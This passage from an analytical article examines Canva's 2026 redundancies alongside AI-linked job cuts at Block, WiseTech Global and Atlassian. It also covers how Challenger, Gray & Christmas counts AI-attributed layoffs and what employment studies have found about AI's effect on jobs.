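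Sprawl does not explain the timing of the layoffs. Canva was already large and complicated in 2024, but it had no mass layoff that year and reportedly added 1,000 people. Revenue was rising quickly, so the company could tolerate some duplication and delay. The same structure became much harder to justify after growth slowed, and the failed AI rollout was one reason for the slowdown.

Obrecht's contrast between sprawl and AI is therefore too simple. Sprawl explains well which parts of the company Canva changed, but the slowdown better explains why it changed them in 2026. Obrecht himself said that AI had contributed to the slowdown.

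### What other software companies said

Three other companies that cut jobs early in 2026 were more willing to mention AI. Jack Dorsey, chief executive of the payments company Block, told staff in February that the company would shrink from more than 10,000 people to just under 6,000. He said the business was strong and that AI tools, together with smaller and flatter teams, had changed how to run a company.

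In the same month, WiseTech Global, an Australian company that makes software for shipping goods, announced that it would cut about 2,000 jobs over two years. Its chief executive, Zubin Appoo, said writing code by hand was no longer the central part of an engineer's work. Atlassian, which makes software for managing projects, announced its own job cuts in March. Its chief executive, Mike Cannon-Brookes, said the cuts would help pay for AI and for selling to large companies. He also said AI had changed the skills Atlassian needed and how many people it needed in some areas.

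| Company | Jobs cut | Share of staff | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | More than 4,000 | Nearly half | AI tools and smaller teams |
| WiseTech Global | About 2,000 | Nearly 30% | AI's effect on programming and other work |
| Atlassian | 1,600 | About 10% | Money for AI and sales, and a change in skills |
| Canva | Not disclosed | 5.5% if a quarter of affected staff left, 16.5% if three-quarters did | Slower growth and a complicated organisation |

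Dorsey and Perkins described similar organisations, with small teams and few layers of management. Dorsey presented AI as a reason such teams could now do the work, while Perkins presented them as a return to Canva's early days. The companies may have had different reasons for the cuts, or the two executives may have described much the same decision differently because they had different audiences. Block's customers are mostly shopkeepers and people sending money, who have less reason than designers to take an AI layoff personally.

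Dorsey's explanation is also open to doubt, because Block had more than tripled its workforce between 2019 and 2023 and may have had far more people than it needed even without AI. Its share price rose sharply after the announcement, and chief executives who see investors reward an AI explanation have a reason to give one.

Atlassian is probably the closest comparison, because it is also a Sydney software company whose investors were nervous about AI. Human Resources Director reported that 480 of Atlassian's 1,600 job cuts were in Australia. Cannon-Brookes said the company needed money and different skills, but he did not claim that AI could do the work of everyone leaving. Canva could have given much the same explanation but chose not to, perhaps more because of its customers' feelings than because of any great difference between the two businesses.

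### What the American count of AI job cuts measures

The best-known figures on AI layoffs come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which counts job cuts announced by US-based employers. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) lists 75,321 cuts for November, up 71% from October. Employers attributed 20,992 of those cuts (28%) to AI, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) ("AI layoffs jump 16-fold in November as restructuring reaches companies outside tech").

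Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) reported that more of the employers now linking cuts to automation were outside technology. Market and economic conditions were still the most common reason, at about a third of the month's cuts. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) quoted Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, as saying of AI, "What is different is who is citing it." He named insurers and consumer product makers.

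From January to November, employers attributed 142,393 job cuts to AI, 21% of the total and 160% more than in the same months of 2025. CFi.CN also reports 214,218 AI cuts since Challenger began tracking them separately in 2023, so about two-thirds came in those eleven months.

The monthly figures for job cuts blamed on AI vary widely. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) gives the total from January to July. Subtracting that and November's figure from the eleven-month total leaves only 8,688 cuts for August, September and October combined. A few large announcements probably caused these swings, since AI's usefulness to employers did not collapse in August and recover in November.

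Challenger's November count may include Procter & Gamble's plan to reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts in November, up from 2,304 a year earlier, and Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, had more cuts than any other state. If Challenger recorded most of that plan under AI, a single company accounts for much of the month's increase. The plan runs for years, so many of the people in November's count had not lost their jobs when the report came out.

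Challenger records the reason an employer gives and does not investigate whether it is true. Block's layoffs can therefore add thousands of jobs to the AI total even if the real cause was overhiring in earlier years. The total also leaves out jobs that an employer replaces with AI but attributes to a "simplification". If Canva were an American company, Perkins's note would have given Challenger little reason to record any of its redundancies under AI.

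Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour market research firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that some people were describing AI as replacing workers en masse, but "we are not seeing that in the labor data". According to the same article, a plan that doesn't specify the work AI will change "looks a lot like plain cost cutting". Canva's plan fails this test because Perkins did not identify any work that AI would do, though she did not present it as an AI plan.

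Answers on official forms suggest that some employers mention AI more readily to investors than to governments. In 2025, New York began asking companies whether automation or similar technology had contributed to a mass layoff. Bloomberg reported in early 2026 that none of about 160 companies filing notices had ticked the box. Some may have exaggerated AI's role elsewhere, and others may have avoided an answer that could draw attention from politicians or unions, but the forms don't show which was more common.

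Employment also depends on more than announced cuts. Total announced cuts in the first eleven months of 2026 were 41% lower than a year earlier, even though technology companies' cuts rose by 16%. The American unemployment rate was 4.1% in October. The 142,393 cuts attributed to AI were less than 0.1% of the country's jobs. Losses of that size could severely harm some occupations and still barely change national figures.

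### What studies of employment have found

Studies that follow workers or companies over time don't rely on employers' announcements. One of the most influential, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), used records from the payroll company ADP covering millions of American workers. It compared jobs that AI could affect heavily with jobs it could affect less, and accounted for changes that affected everyone at the same company.

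In the first version of the study, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen since late 2022 by 13% in the most exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones. Employment of software developers in that age group had fallen by nearly 20% from its peak. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had not fallen similarly. This is fairly strong evidence that AI affected beginners, although it was not the only change after 2022. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, and borrowing had become more expensive.

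*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, 2025) examined job histories for 62 million workers at 285,000 American companies. Adopters were defined as companies that had advertised for someone to build generative AI into their work. These companies came to employ fewer junior staff than comparable companies, mainly because they hired fewer rather than dismissed more.

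Canva's restructure does not fit that pattern very well. If AI mostly reduces hiring of beginners, a company can shrink slowly as people leave, without a mass layoff or a large severance bill. Canva may also have been doing this, but the November redundancies were a different kind of decision. Canva also removed management layers, which would tend to affect experienced people more than new graduates.

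Other researchers have found little effect. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations where chatbots were likely to be useful and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Workers reported saving about 3% of their time on average, but the study found no significant effect on earnings or hours and ruled out average effects larger than 1%.

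*Firm Data on AI* by Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, found much the same among a larger set of employers. More than 80% said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their companies over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three. Their forecasts are guesses, but they are the people who decide how many staff to employ.

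The studies' findings conflict less than their headlines suggest, because hiring of young programmers can fall sharply while average employment across many occupations barely changes. All of the studies use data from before the more capable AI agents of 2026, and Humlum and Vestergaard's surveys ended in 2024. They are good evidence that AI had not caused mass unemployment by 2025, but weak evidence of what a software company could do with AI in November 2026.

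An average also cannot show what happened at one company. Canva had already replaced a small team of writers with engineers using AI, a change too small to show up in a study of 62 million people. To find out whether it replaced other staff this way in 2026, researchers would need to know which jobs it cut and who or what now does that work.
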